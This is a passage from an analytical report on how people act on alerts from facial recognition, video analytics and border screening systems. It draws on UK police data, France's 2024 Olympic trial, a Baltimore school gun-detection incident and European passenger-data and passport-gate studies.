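As with baggage, misses leave no record, so only tests can estimate how many people on the watchlist pass the cameras without an alert. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the Essex system correctly identified 94% of Black men on the list but 86% of white men. A Black man on the list would therefore be more likely to be stopped than a white man on it, even if the software never raised a false alert. Essex Police had paused its deployments by the time the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO,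 audited the force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks.

### Correct matches that lead to no action

In 2018 operators mostly had to decide whether the software had found the right person. Now that it usually does, the harder decision is what to do about that person. The Met's 2026 table lists 1,496 arrests, 312 other outcomes and 1,051 cases of "no action", which is more than a third of all alerts. A few rows don't add up exactly, but nearly all the "no action" cases followed alerts that the force had confirmed as true.

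The table doesn't define "no action". If officers confirmed these matches by checking identities, about a thousand people had an encounter with the police that went no further. Some may have been wanted on a warrant that a court had already dealt with. Others may have been on the list because of court-imposed conditions that they were obeying. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders after alerts and found three in breach of their conditions. The software had identified the other 27 correctly, but officers had no breach to act on.

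Outcomes vary widely between deployments. Outside Tooting Broadway station on 26 March 2026, 15 alerts led to two arrests and 12 cases of no action. In Victoria Street on 14 July, officers arrested seven of the eight people flagged. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows similar variation. Of 11 alerts in the city centre on 29 December 2025, three ended in arrest, seven in some other outcome and none in "no action". A week later, eight alerts at the same location led to three arrests and five cases of no action. Differences in who was on the list, which officers were deployed or how they filled in the form could explain this.

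Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objected that most of the people the Met's cameras had flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. Officers arrested 46% of those flagged that year, and 52% in the 2026 figures. The objection is to the watchlist, because an operator can reject a match that looks wrong, but when the match is right, being on the list is already a reason to approach the person.

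### How an alert shapes suspicion

Officers get little practice in doubting a system that is nearly always right. The Met had one false alert for every 17 deployments in 2026, so an officer could work for weeks without seeing one. False alerts are also hard to spot, because the software raises them only for people who closely resemble someone on the watchlist.

The few published cases suggest that officers catch some of these errors but miss most. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in the year to September 2025, officers left four alone and spoke to six, each for under five minutes. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said that all nine false alerts had led to an interaction with the person. In total, 15 of the 19 false alerts led to an encounter. Neither force arrested anyone because of a false alert. The numbers are small, and the forces don't explain why officers left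 the four people in London alone.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Even if half the people scanned had been Black, a group of ten would include eight or more Black people by chance only about once in 18 times. The Met cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system balanced for ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Both findings could be correct. If a watchlist contains many Black men, a Black passer-by has more chances of resembling one of them.

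Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reviews research on what happens once officers approach someone. In a 2019 report on the Met's trials, Fussey and the human rights lawyer Daragh Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on a match unless something stopped them. In September 2025 the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued that a match alone does not amount to the reasonable suspicion that police in England and Wales need to detain someone. Officers may ask a flagged person who she is, but Yeung and Li argue that she may decline to answer.

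The case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, shows how little that right can protect someone on the street. The Met's cameras wrongly matched him to a suspect as he came home from volunteering with a youth group in Croydon. He showed officers several identity documents, but they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded scans of his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. A street stop is supposed to correct a mistaken adjudication. These officers had better evidence than the operators ever see, yet they gave more weight to the alert. This is a single case, and it is more damning than the average stop that the Met reports.

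The cameras can also create suspicion without an alert. During a deployment in Romford in 2019, officers stopped two people who had covered their faces near the van to avoid being scanned.

Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that deference to the system can make a human decision effectively automated. They recommended that forces monitor how often and in what circumstances officers depart from the system's advice. The Met's table lists arrests and false alerts for each deployment, but not how many matches the operators rejected, so it doesn't show whether they still accept about 60% of alerts, as in the trials, or nearly all of them.

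Some forces are also trying operator-initiated facial recognition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* describes. An officer stops someone on suspicion and then checks her face against a watchlist. The software can't prompt the stop, but the officer chooses whom to check, and prejudice may influence that choice.

### The police case

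The Met mainly argues that the cameras find people whom officers would otherwise struggle to trace. It had used the technology to make more than 2,100 arrests by the time it won a High Court case over it in 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 concerned violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. The force also says that officers always decide what, if anything, to do about an alert.

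The Met also argues that the cameras can be used to enforce court orders that are otherwise hard to check. In July 2025 the cameras flagged a registered sex offender in Lewisham who was under an order not to hide his internet history. No one was looking for him, and the alert showed officers only that he was there. They had to decide to inspect his device, where they found a private browsing application. He is serving 20 months in prison. Both the alert and the officers' discretion worked as the Met says they should.

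Evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, mounted on lampposts and similar supports. Operators monitored them remotely while other officers waited on the street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from over 470,000 passers-by and a plan to install such cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. That comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of other changes in Croydon, including the extra officers who came with them.

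Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the Met's commissioner partly credited the technology for London's low murder count in 2025. There were 97 murders that year, and the Met made 1,135 arrests with facial recognition. No one can say how many deaths the arrests prevented without knowing what those people would have done if they had stayed free.

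Critics also question whether the cameras are a good use of officers. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, argues that the Met can't prove its claim of greater impact without publishing the costs. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial on London's railways, which scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests. At the rate the Met achieved on the streets in 2026, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests.

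## Camera alerts: deciding whether a scene matters

An identity check can usually settle whether a face match was right. Video analytics raises a different problem, because an alert can be accurate and still require no action. The software may correctly report that a suitcase has stood alone for a minute, or that someone has stepped onto a railway track. The operator then has to work out whether the suitcase's owner is just out of view, or whether the person on the track works there.

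### Turning a scene into a rule

Engineers choose visible events that sometimes go with danger, much as airports use metal as a sign of weapons. A supplier trains the software on short video clips, each with a label that says whether it contains the event. Staff then set up each camera by drawing a zone on the picture, choosing the events to look for inside it and setting a threshold. Rules from a recent French trial give an idea of the result:

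- An intrusion is a person or vehicle inside a zone that staff have marked as forbidden.
- A crowd is too dense if, for example, it has more than ten people at over five per square metre.
- An object is abandoned if nobody has been next to it for a set time, such as a minute.
- Wrong-way movement is a person or vehicle going against the permitted direction.

Even a simple zone is hard to draw, because the picture is flat. A passenger standing safely on a platform can seem to be on the track if her head and chest overlap it in the image. Staff can shrink the zone to avoid this, but they still want to detect someone sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger but appears only partly inside the zone.

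The rule also leaves out its purpose, so a maintenance worker and a saboteur both break the rule about the track. An alert is correct if the scene meets the rule's conditions, and relevant if it gives somebody a reason to act. Relevance depends on the operator's job as well as on the scene. A crowd building up behind a broken ticket machine matters to a station manager, who wants passengers to keep moving, but may not concern a security officer.

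### France's Olympic experiment

The most detailed public evidence on such alerts comes from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial that France set up for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse security camera images in real time until 31 March 2025, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The cameras had to be at or near the venues or on public transport serving them, and a prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use.

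A decree listed eight events that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- intrusions into forbidden or sensitive zones
- people on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The law banned face recognition and other biometric techniques. An alert alone could not justify a decision about anyone, and people had to stay in control of the system. The limits also applied within each use, so software could report an abandoned bag, for instance, but could not search for the person who had left it.

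Four organisations took part. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, while the town of Cannes used a product from its competitor Videtics. Between April and December 2024 they ran the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. *Rapport d'information*, a Senate report on the trial (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), put the total cost at about €0.9 million.

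The evaluation committee had an independent chair, a group of independent members that included four parliamentarians, and a group representing the users. Members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games and talked to the operators. However, the figures came from the organisations using the software, each of which had devised its own measures. The trial also had no matched sites without the software, so it can't show how many of the same incidents staff would have noticed anyway.

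### What the alerts were worth

The table gives the main results from the Games. "Relevant" means that RATP passed the alert to its security control centre, or that SNCF considered the object worth checking.

| User and period | Event | Alerts | Share correct | Relevant alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 22% | 2 |
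| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 88% | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 38% | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 90% | no separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 100% | no separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 57% | no separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 100% | no separate figure |

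RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. Three-quarters were correct, but only 14, or about one in 150 of all alerts, were relevant. More accurate software could have eliminated the 516 false alerts, but operators would still have received 1,555 correct ones that needed no action. RATP attributed the gap between correct and relevant alerts to the many staff already in its stations, who were dealing with problems before the control room could send help.

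In SNCF's figures, 168 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false. The software had mistaken station furniture for luggage in 94 cases, and puddles, reflections or patches of light in another 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. The other 21 were for objects worth a closer look, but SNCF did not send a team for any of them during the Olympics.

The Paris police did not collect statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet used to the software. At the Paralympics, they reported that 55 alerts were useful and led the control room to take some action. But the Comité d'évaluation counted only one police intervention that would not have happened without the software, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris. Most of the 55 actions were therefore probably smaller steps, or responses to things officers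 would have noticed anyway.

The worst start was in Cannes, where software on 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days during the May 2024 film festival, or about two a minute. The town had one police officer per shift to handle them. Officers reviewed 25,639 of the alerts, and none required anyone to go and look. Everyone the software correctly detected in a forbidden zone was a member of the festival venue's security staff.

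Cannes also used the software to detect guns, which no other user tried. At the festival, it raised alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some police weapons worn close to the body. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen lower cameras and set them up more carefully, and the software detected toy pistols and the rifles of soldiers on patrol. This was technical progress, but the alerts about soldiers were unnecessary. Across all the town's trials, officers went out to check only one alert, for a blunt katana that someone had won at the funfair.

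The committee found performance broadly satisfactory for intrusions, wrong-way movement and crowd density, uneven for abandoned objects and weapons, and very poor for fires and falls. The fire detectors reacted to flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise. In Cannes, the software once mistook a pavement for a person lying on the ground. The Paris police dropped fall detection before they began using the system in earnest, because it confused people with any object of similar size.

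### Why true and false alerts are hard to separate

The committee distinguished two kinds of false positive. A technical one is a misreading of the scene, such as taking a puddle for a suitcase. An operational one matches what the system was set to detect but is of no interest to the operator, such as the maintenance worker on the track. Users who count only technical errors will report much higher accuracy than users who count both. SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics were right 38% of the time when only technical errors were counted, and 8% when both kinds were.

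Some alerts are neither clearly correct nor clearly false. For example, a man might put down his suitcase and stand a metre away, just outside the camera's view. The bag is not abandoned, but nothing in the picture shows that. The committee thought an alert about the bag could still count as a success, since it prompts an operator to check. On that view, an alert is correct if it is a reasonable interpretation of the picture, even if it is wrong about what is actually happening.

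Each organisation had to set its own criteria for relevance. SNCF treated an object as irrelevant if staff could see its contents or if it had none, like a broom or a bucket. A closed bag, an opaque bin liner or a gas cylinder could be relevant. This rule is sensible for a railway worried about bombs, but it means SNCF's figures aren't strictly comparable with RATP's, even though both used the same software.

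The settings also affected the figures. Users often set the density threshold high to avoid overloading their operators, which partly explains why there were so few false alerts. All five crowd-density alerts from SNCF's software at the Olympics were correct. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it got no alerts during the Games. It also set a minimum of 30 seconds between repeated alerts for the same event in the same place. At that setting, a cleaner who spends ten minutes in a forbidden zone could trigger about 20 alerts, so the number of alerts can be very different from the number of incidents.

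Some of the published totals conflict. The committee reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct. That would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts, but the committee counts only 660 across all six events in SNCF's figures. RATP describes 62 "operational interventions" based directly on alerts, but the committee says operators referred 62 cases to the control centre for further checks, and only some of these led to an intervention.

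Users rarely measured how many events the software missed, which would have required people to watch the same footage. SNCF searched its incident records for events the software should have caught and found none. At the committee's request, the Paris police checked one day at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had detected two police patrols entering the forbidden zone that day, and the police confirmed that no other patrol had been there. The committee would have liked staff to stage intrusions and leave bags unattended to see what the software would miss.

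Operators also had to work out what had triggered an alert, because it gave the camera, the time and the type of event but marked nothing on the picture. SNCF preferred this because it wanted operators to analyse the scene without being influenced, while RATP would have liked the software to show the cause. The experiments on baggage screeners give SNCF's view some support, since a frame around the wrong object made screeners miss knives elsewhere in the bag. But an intruder may have left the picture by the time an operator looks, and SNCF's own operators said the reason for an alert was not always easy to find.

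The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. An operator can correct this error by glancing at the screen, but the alert has already drawn a security officer's attention to someone who was only staying in one place.

### Staff, training and follow-up

The four users organised the work differently. SNCF added no staff and gave the alerts to eight video operators already on duty, because early tests had produced few alerts. RATP put its operators in a separate room, where they checked doubtful cases in pairs and looked at nearby cameras for another angle. If they thought an alert might be serious, they contacted the security control centre, which decided whether to send anyone.

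Cannes could use only municipal police officers to watch the screens, because the decree excluded the civilian staff who normally watch the town's cameras. This took officers off the street. In Paris, the police found that alerts needed one operator's full attention, which was hard to provide during a major event. Their operators worked with three different interfaces, heard no sound when a new alert arrived and had to record each alert by hand in a spreadsheet.

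Training was brief. RATP's operators had about an hour on the software, plus training on data protection. The Paris police had two hours, with no specific course on civil liberties, which the force said all officers cover in basic training. SNCF provided three two-hour sessions, including one on ethics that it added on its own initiative. Cannes held a day of training before each event. The committee found the software easy to learn, so an hour or two may have been enough to operate it. Deciding which alerts matter takes longer to learn, and users said they improved with practice. The software did not learn during the trial, so the improvement came from better settings and from operators who knew what to expect.

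Very few alerts led to an intervention. SNCF counted seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object, against 1,552 alerts over 56 days. One led to a formal report against a person in a closed tunnel. In another, an operator saw someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, and police later arrested the person. According to SNCF, this person had been willing to climb under a locomotive, and an accident could have disrupted trains to London for hours. A single case like this could justify many checks that find nothing. The committee warned against judging the system by interventions alone, because an operator who looks at an alert and rules out a problem has also done something useful.

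Response time mattered as much as accuracy. SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could respond quickly, since a correct alert about someone crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest officer is several minutes away. It also left out the stations near the Stade de France, which were full of police. The software was most useful where officers were too few to watch the whole site but close enough to respond quickly. At Vaires-sur-Marne, for example, officers watched a large uninhabited area with software and drones, and had bicycle patrols nearby.

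Operators generally liked the system, even when it was often wrong. One at SNCF said in April 2024 that the false alerts didn't bother him, because he always understood what had caused them. Five of the six railway video operators who answered an internal survey wanted the trials to continue. Officers in Cannes found the large number of alerts during the festival discouraging, but were more positive after the later events. A Paris police officer was more guarded and called the software "perhaps the future, not the present".

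### The Senate's reading and the law since

Dumont and de La Gontrie, the two senators who reviewed the trial in February 2025, concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Most events had lasted only two or three days, users could not choose their supplier, and only two products had been tested in practice. The software could also add little at the Games because the police presence was exceptional. The senators favoured a longer experiment with stronger safeguards, and noted that all four users wanted to keep the technology.

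This reading is fair for intrusions, where the software worked reasonably well but had few chances to be useful. It is too favorable to fire and fall detection, which failed for technical reasons that the number of police would not have changed. The users' support is also weak evidence that the system was effective, since they had invested in it and several hoped to use it more widely.

Users particularly disliked that the software was tied to major events. During the Games, fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights in a row. The police considered using the software to watch the spot, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Staff looked through the camera footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

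The 2023 law authorised this kind of real-time analysis only until 31 March 2025. Article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps would allow a new trial period. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) described this as a two-year extension and proposed deleting the article, but deputies rejected the amendment. A joint committee of both houses then agreed on the article, and the Sénat's record of the meeting mentions more ethical support for the officers involved. The agreement does not change the law, so the analysis will have a legal basis again only once the article is in force. According to the Assemblée nationale's paper on the bill, lessons from the 2024 Games do not fully carry over to 2030.

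French law separately allows police to use software on recorded footage in criminal investigations, under a judge's authority. Outside these frameworks, companies have had little success arguing that their products are legal. The data protection regulator found that the company Veesion's software for detecting suspicious gestures did not comply with the law. In June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected Veesion's urgent challenge.

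### Reading a screen without an alert

Researchers studied camera operators long before software began to choose scenes for them. The sociologist Gavin Smith observed operators in British control rooms and stressed that cameras achieve little until someone interprets the pictures. Operators often had no sound and little context, so they drew on experience to work out who people were and what they were doing. Heebels and van Aalst (2020) found that operators in a Rotterdam control room interpreted scenes collectively, relying on colleagues and on what they knew about the area. Piza and Moton (2023) examined operators' discretion in proactive monitoring, where staff decide whom to watch and for how long.

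All three studies concern live watching without automated alerts, so they can't show how often operators would accept or dismiss an alert. But they help identify how the software changes the job. An operator who picks out a man on a street corner already has some reason for watching him, even if it is only a stereotype. With an alert, the software selects the scene and the operator has to find the reason afterwards. SNCF's operators did this whenever they searched a picture for what had triggered the system.

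The software reduces operators' discretion over where to look more in some control rooms than in others. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen video operators, so nobody would have been watching most of the scenes that triggered alerts. In a small control room whose operators know the area well, alerts could pull them away from something they had good reason to watch.

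The Rotterdam findings also suggest that operators should discuss doubtful alerts. RATP's paired checks allowed this, and the Comité d'évaluation asked whether joint decisions should become more common. But colleagues can correct one another only if they know what the others have decided, and a case in the United States shows what can happen when they don't.

### One alert, fifteen recipients

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. The school's cameras ran Omnilert, software that looks for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out what happened:

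| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers look at it and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The reviewers were the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a school safety facilitator who worked with the county police. They were responsible for judging the alert and took about two minutes to do so correctly. Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for information.

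The principal was one of them, and reported the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it, without knowing about the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education later investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The system had texted the cancellation to the principal, who had opened the link to the video and was enlarging the image of the student's hand. The inspector general noted that someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook a new message. The principal also tried to reach the district's safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

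Fifteen people received the original alert, ten of them in the police department, and one of the reviewers also worked with the police. Yet the district's timeline doesn't record anyone telling the school resource officer or the precinct that the alert had been cancelled. The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had reported an object that might be a gun, but the officers who drove to the school, who had less information than the reviewers, were looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

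Accounts differ on what the software detected. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other image problems had made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the bag had not triggered the alert, and pointed to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

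Allen is Black, and WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that his family and others believed the system was racially biased. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. But software can still be biased without considering race, as the airport scanners' false alarms on Black women's hair show. To test for bias, the district would have to compare false alert rates between groups of students. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white. A finding about the software can't answer that question, which is about the principal's judgement.

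Baltimore County has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since it bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Reviewers therefore filter out nearly all alerts, so it is risky to show unfiltered ones to people who can call the police themselves. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and train staff twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that earlier training took place as the district described, because there were no attendance records.

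The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It told administrators to contact senior safety or school officials directly with concerns about an alert, and the police promised to remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The Baltimore Banner reported that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where officers had confronted him. That month the software flagged a possible gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the school moved its students and police found no threat.

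## Border systems: deciding what a risk flag or a refused gate means

The reviewers in Baltimore County at least had a picture to look at. A border analyst may have only a name, a date of birth and a booking, and the traveller may still be in the air. Border systems issue three main kinds of alert, and each calls for a different response:

- A rule-based hit means that a booking fits a pattern, such as a known smuggling route. Nobody is looking for this traveller by name. An analyst has to judge whether the booking has an innocent explanation and, if it doesn't seem to, can ask officers at the airport to look into it.
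- A watchlist hit means that a traveller's details resemble an entry on a list of wanted people or documents. The analyst has to establish whether the two really match. If they do, the type of entry determines whether officers should arrest the person, refuse entry or quietly note that she has passed.
- A refused gate means that an automated passport gate has stayed shut. An officer has to find out whether the face, the database or the equipment is the reason, and then open the gate or take over the check.

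Watchlist matching mostly uses advance passenger information, which the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* describes as the identity, document and flight details that airlines collect at check-in. Rule-based screening mostly uses the passenger name record, the airline's commercial booking file, which may include payment details, email addresses and travel companions. The Commission expects advance information to speed up border checks for most travellers, but someone has to work out what a hit means for the minority who have one.

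### Reading a hit at a targeting centre

*Decisions at the data border* (Hall, 2017) draws on interviews with 25 people who screen passenger data at a European targeting centre, an open-plan office where police, immigration and customs staff work around the clock. Security rules prevented Hall from observing them at work, so the study records how analysts described their decisions.

An analyst compares each possible watchlist hit with passport, visa and other records. If a hit looks right, a senior colleague checks it and can alert the border. The software scores hits from 91 to 100. One analyst said that a 91 was really no match, and that even a 100 was sometimes wrong. The software lists people born in 2001 and 2011 as a possible match because the years differ by one digit, although the people are ten years apart in age. Because the data was so poor, the analyst could often dismiss one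 hit after another at a glance.

Other hits took more thought. A passenger flying to northern Iraq had the same name as a man on the watchlist, Mohammed Ali, and the same birth date, 1 January 1990. The analyst dropped the hit partly because thousands of people share that name and a birthday of 1 January, which is often used as a placeholder when only the year is recorded. The analyst also "knew" that the man on the list, an Afghan, wouldn't want to go to northern Iraq. The first reason is sound, because a match on very common details is weak evidence. The second is a guess about a whole nationality, and a wanted man might have good reason to choose an unexpected destination.

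Analysts also "enriched" hits by adding what the data left out. One described a traveller who had flown from São Paulo to Madrid, then to Australia and on to the analyst's own country. The route stayed suspicious until the analyst found an explanation, such as an employer with offices worldwide. Another analyst said a frequent budget flyer to the Mediterranean could be a cigarette smuggler, a golfer or an expatriate. A family may arrive for a holiday at midnight, which seems odd, because late flights are cheap. The analyst can't ask the passenger anything, whereas a baggage screener with similar doubts could have the bag opened.

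Enriching can also spread suspicion to people the system has not flagged. An analyst looking up a known smuggler might notice another passenger with the same surname, run a check and find that this person's travel history is worse.

### Discretion and discernment

Analysts who had once worked as immigration officers told Hall they had lost discretion. As an officer, one had sometimes let people leave the country by themselves instead of detaining them. At the centre, a senior analyst said that junior colleagues "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all". Senior analysts did not feel they decided much either, because officers at the border chose what to do with each alert.

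Hall argues that the analysts were still exercising judgement, of a kind better described as discernment. Discretion in the modern sense means choosing whether to apply a rule to a case, while discernment means trying to see what the case is. Both ideas go back to the Latin *discretio*, which Christian writers used for telling true visions from false ones. Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris, wrote a treatise on the problem in 1401 and held that no general rule could always tell true visions from false. Hall sees the same difficulty at the targeting centre, where analysts work backwards from the software's result to find out why the rule picked a particular traveller and whether it was right to.

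The distinction explains how the analysts could feel powerless and still describe making many judgements, because they had little say over what happened to a traveller but a great deal over who the traveller appeared to be. The two overlap in practice, since an analyst who decides how long to search for an explanation before dropping a hit also exercises discretion. Analysts also helped to write the rules. One gave the example of setting the system to pick out passengers on a certain flight who had collected their tickets three days before departure.

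How the centre assigned blame could also influence these choices. The centre treated claiming a hit and then mishandling it as the most serious mistake, worse than missing a suspect. "If we completely don't notice something, then I think we get away with it," one analyst said. This gave staff a reason to follow the protocol closely once they had claimed a hit, and perhaps a reason not to claim a doubtful one. We can't tell from Hall's interviews how often either happened.

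### How many hits survive review

Germany publishes unusually detailed figures on air passenger data in government answers to parliamentary questions and in two Bundestag documents, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Analysts reviewed every case by hand, as the law requires. Frequent flyers count more than once in the passenger totals.

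| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Alerts passed on about objects | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Actions against people, once found and identified | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among these actions | 1,525 | 1,556 |

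Analysts dropped almost six in ten cases. About three-quarters of the cases they passed on in 2025 concerned objects, probably mostly travel documents reported lost or stolen. The government has no data on the outcomes of those cases.

That leaves roughly 24,000 alerts about people, although the subtraction is approximate because one case can contain several hits. Officers found the passenger and confirmed the match in 12,819 cases, or about half. The rest weren't necessarily mistakes, since some people book a flight and never board it, as the members of parliament who asked for the figures pointed out. The most common action was an open check, in 5,408 cases. Officers made about one arrest for every 160 cases that analysts reviewed.

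These figures are mostly about watchlists and are of very little use for assessing rule-based hits, which are harder to judge. Patterns produced only 2% of the cases in 2025, and the government doesn't report separately how many of those cases analysts passed on or what officers found. In October 2025 the system was running 83 patterns, 53 of them for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. One had been active since December 2021, possibly because it works, but the published data can't confirm that.

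Older figures suggest that analysts used to pass on a smaller share of hits. In 2022, according to an earlier Bundestag paper, German analysts passed on 87,845 of 441,608 hits, or 20%. A letter from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites figures for the whole EU in 2019, when automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers and analysts passed on 0.11%, or about one flagged passenger in five. The newer German figures combine repeated hits on the same trip into one case, so the apparent rise since 2022 may come from the way hits are counted. The small EU percentages show that the systems flag few people, but they do not show whether those are the right people. The Commission nevertheless took them as a sign that the systems deliver targeted results.

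A correct match is also only as reliable as the database entry it matches. Bellanova and Glouftsios's *Controlling the Schengen Information System (SIS II)* describes the maintenance work behind the alerts in Europe's shared database of wanted people and objects. Frontline officers seldom see the work that keeps an alert accurate, and the alert looks to them like a plain fact.

### When a passport gate stays shut

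At a passport gate, the officer can see the traveller. For *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport* (2019), Møhl spent five months in 2016 and 2017 with the border guards at Copenhagen Airport. About 19,500 people a day crossed the airport's outer border of the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks between them. Møhl wore a police badge, and travellers mistook the anthropologist for an officer, so the study mainly shows the guards' side.

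A passenger with a biometric European passport scans it, and a glass door opens. Inside, a camera compares her face with the photo on the passport's chip. A second door opens if the similarity score reaches the threshold and the police databases return no hit. A civilian guard called Sandra watched six of these gates from a glass booth, with one screen for the gates and another for the databases.

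Sandra could see the cause of many refusals. The software sometimes counted a passenger with a lot of hand luggage as two people, and on sunny summer days the light was too bright for the camera. Sometimes the software failed to match a face that she could match easily by comparing the screen with the person. In such cases she opened the gate herself.

A database hit put a thick red edge and a warning triangle on Sandra's screen. Most hits were false, often because a surname or part of a document number matched by chance. She compared the details and called a police officer if she was unsure, since civilian guards, who train for nine weeks, have no power to take action against anyone. Some correct hits had nothing to do with the border. For example, a passenger might have to hand in a driving licence that the authorities had withdrawn.

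The guards had mixed evidence on whether they or the gates were better at spotting impostors. After an airline's security agent caught a man travelling on someone else's passport, the police document unit tested him at a gate three times, and he almost got through once. Sandra concluded that neither the machine nor the human eye is always better, though one man's three attempts can't show how often either fails.

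The gates could also lead officers to suspect a traveller without issuing an alert. A man stopped to look at the gates and then walked over to the manual desk, and Sandra warned her colleagues there. He turned out to be using someone else's EU passport. Sandra had also noted that he looked East African, so it is hard to tell how much of her suspicion came from his change of direction and how much from his appearance.

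### Who answers for the gate

When the gate refuses a traveller and the guard lets him through, the guard is fairly clearly responsible, because she has judged that the face matches the passport despite the machine's result. If there is a database hit, a police officer decides whether to hold the traveller. When the gate wrongly accepts someone, responsibility lies with whoever set the match threshold.

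At Copenhagen airport, it was hard to find out who had decided what score travellers needed to pass the gates. In Møhl's illustrative figures, Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended about 50. The airport company wanted 42, so that passengers would reach the shops and their flights sooner, while the police wanted to follow Frontex. The firm that maintained the gates set a number in between. Guards noticed that people were passing with lower scores and knew that a technician had changed the setting, but not who had decided on the change. Møhl calls this "organized irresponsibility", a phrase from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

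The Danish police were formally in charge of border control, so a court might find the question easier than the guards did. But the airport company had an advantage in the negotiation. Ceiling sensors tracked every passenger, and a screen showed those waiting at the manual desks as red dots and those at the gates as blue dots. The company graphed this data to argue for faster checks, while the police could not produce a similar graph of the impostors whom a lower threshold would let in.

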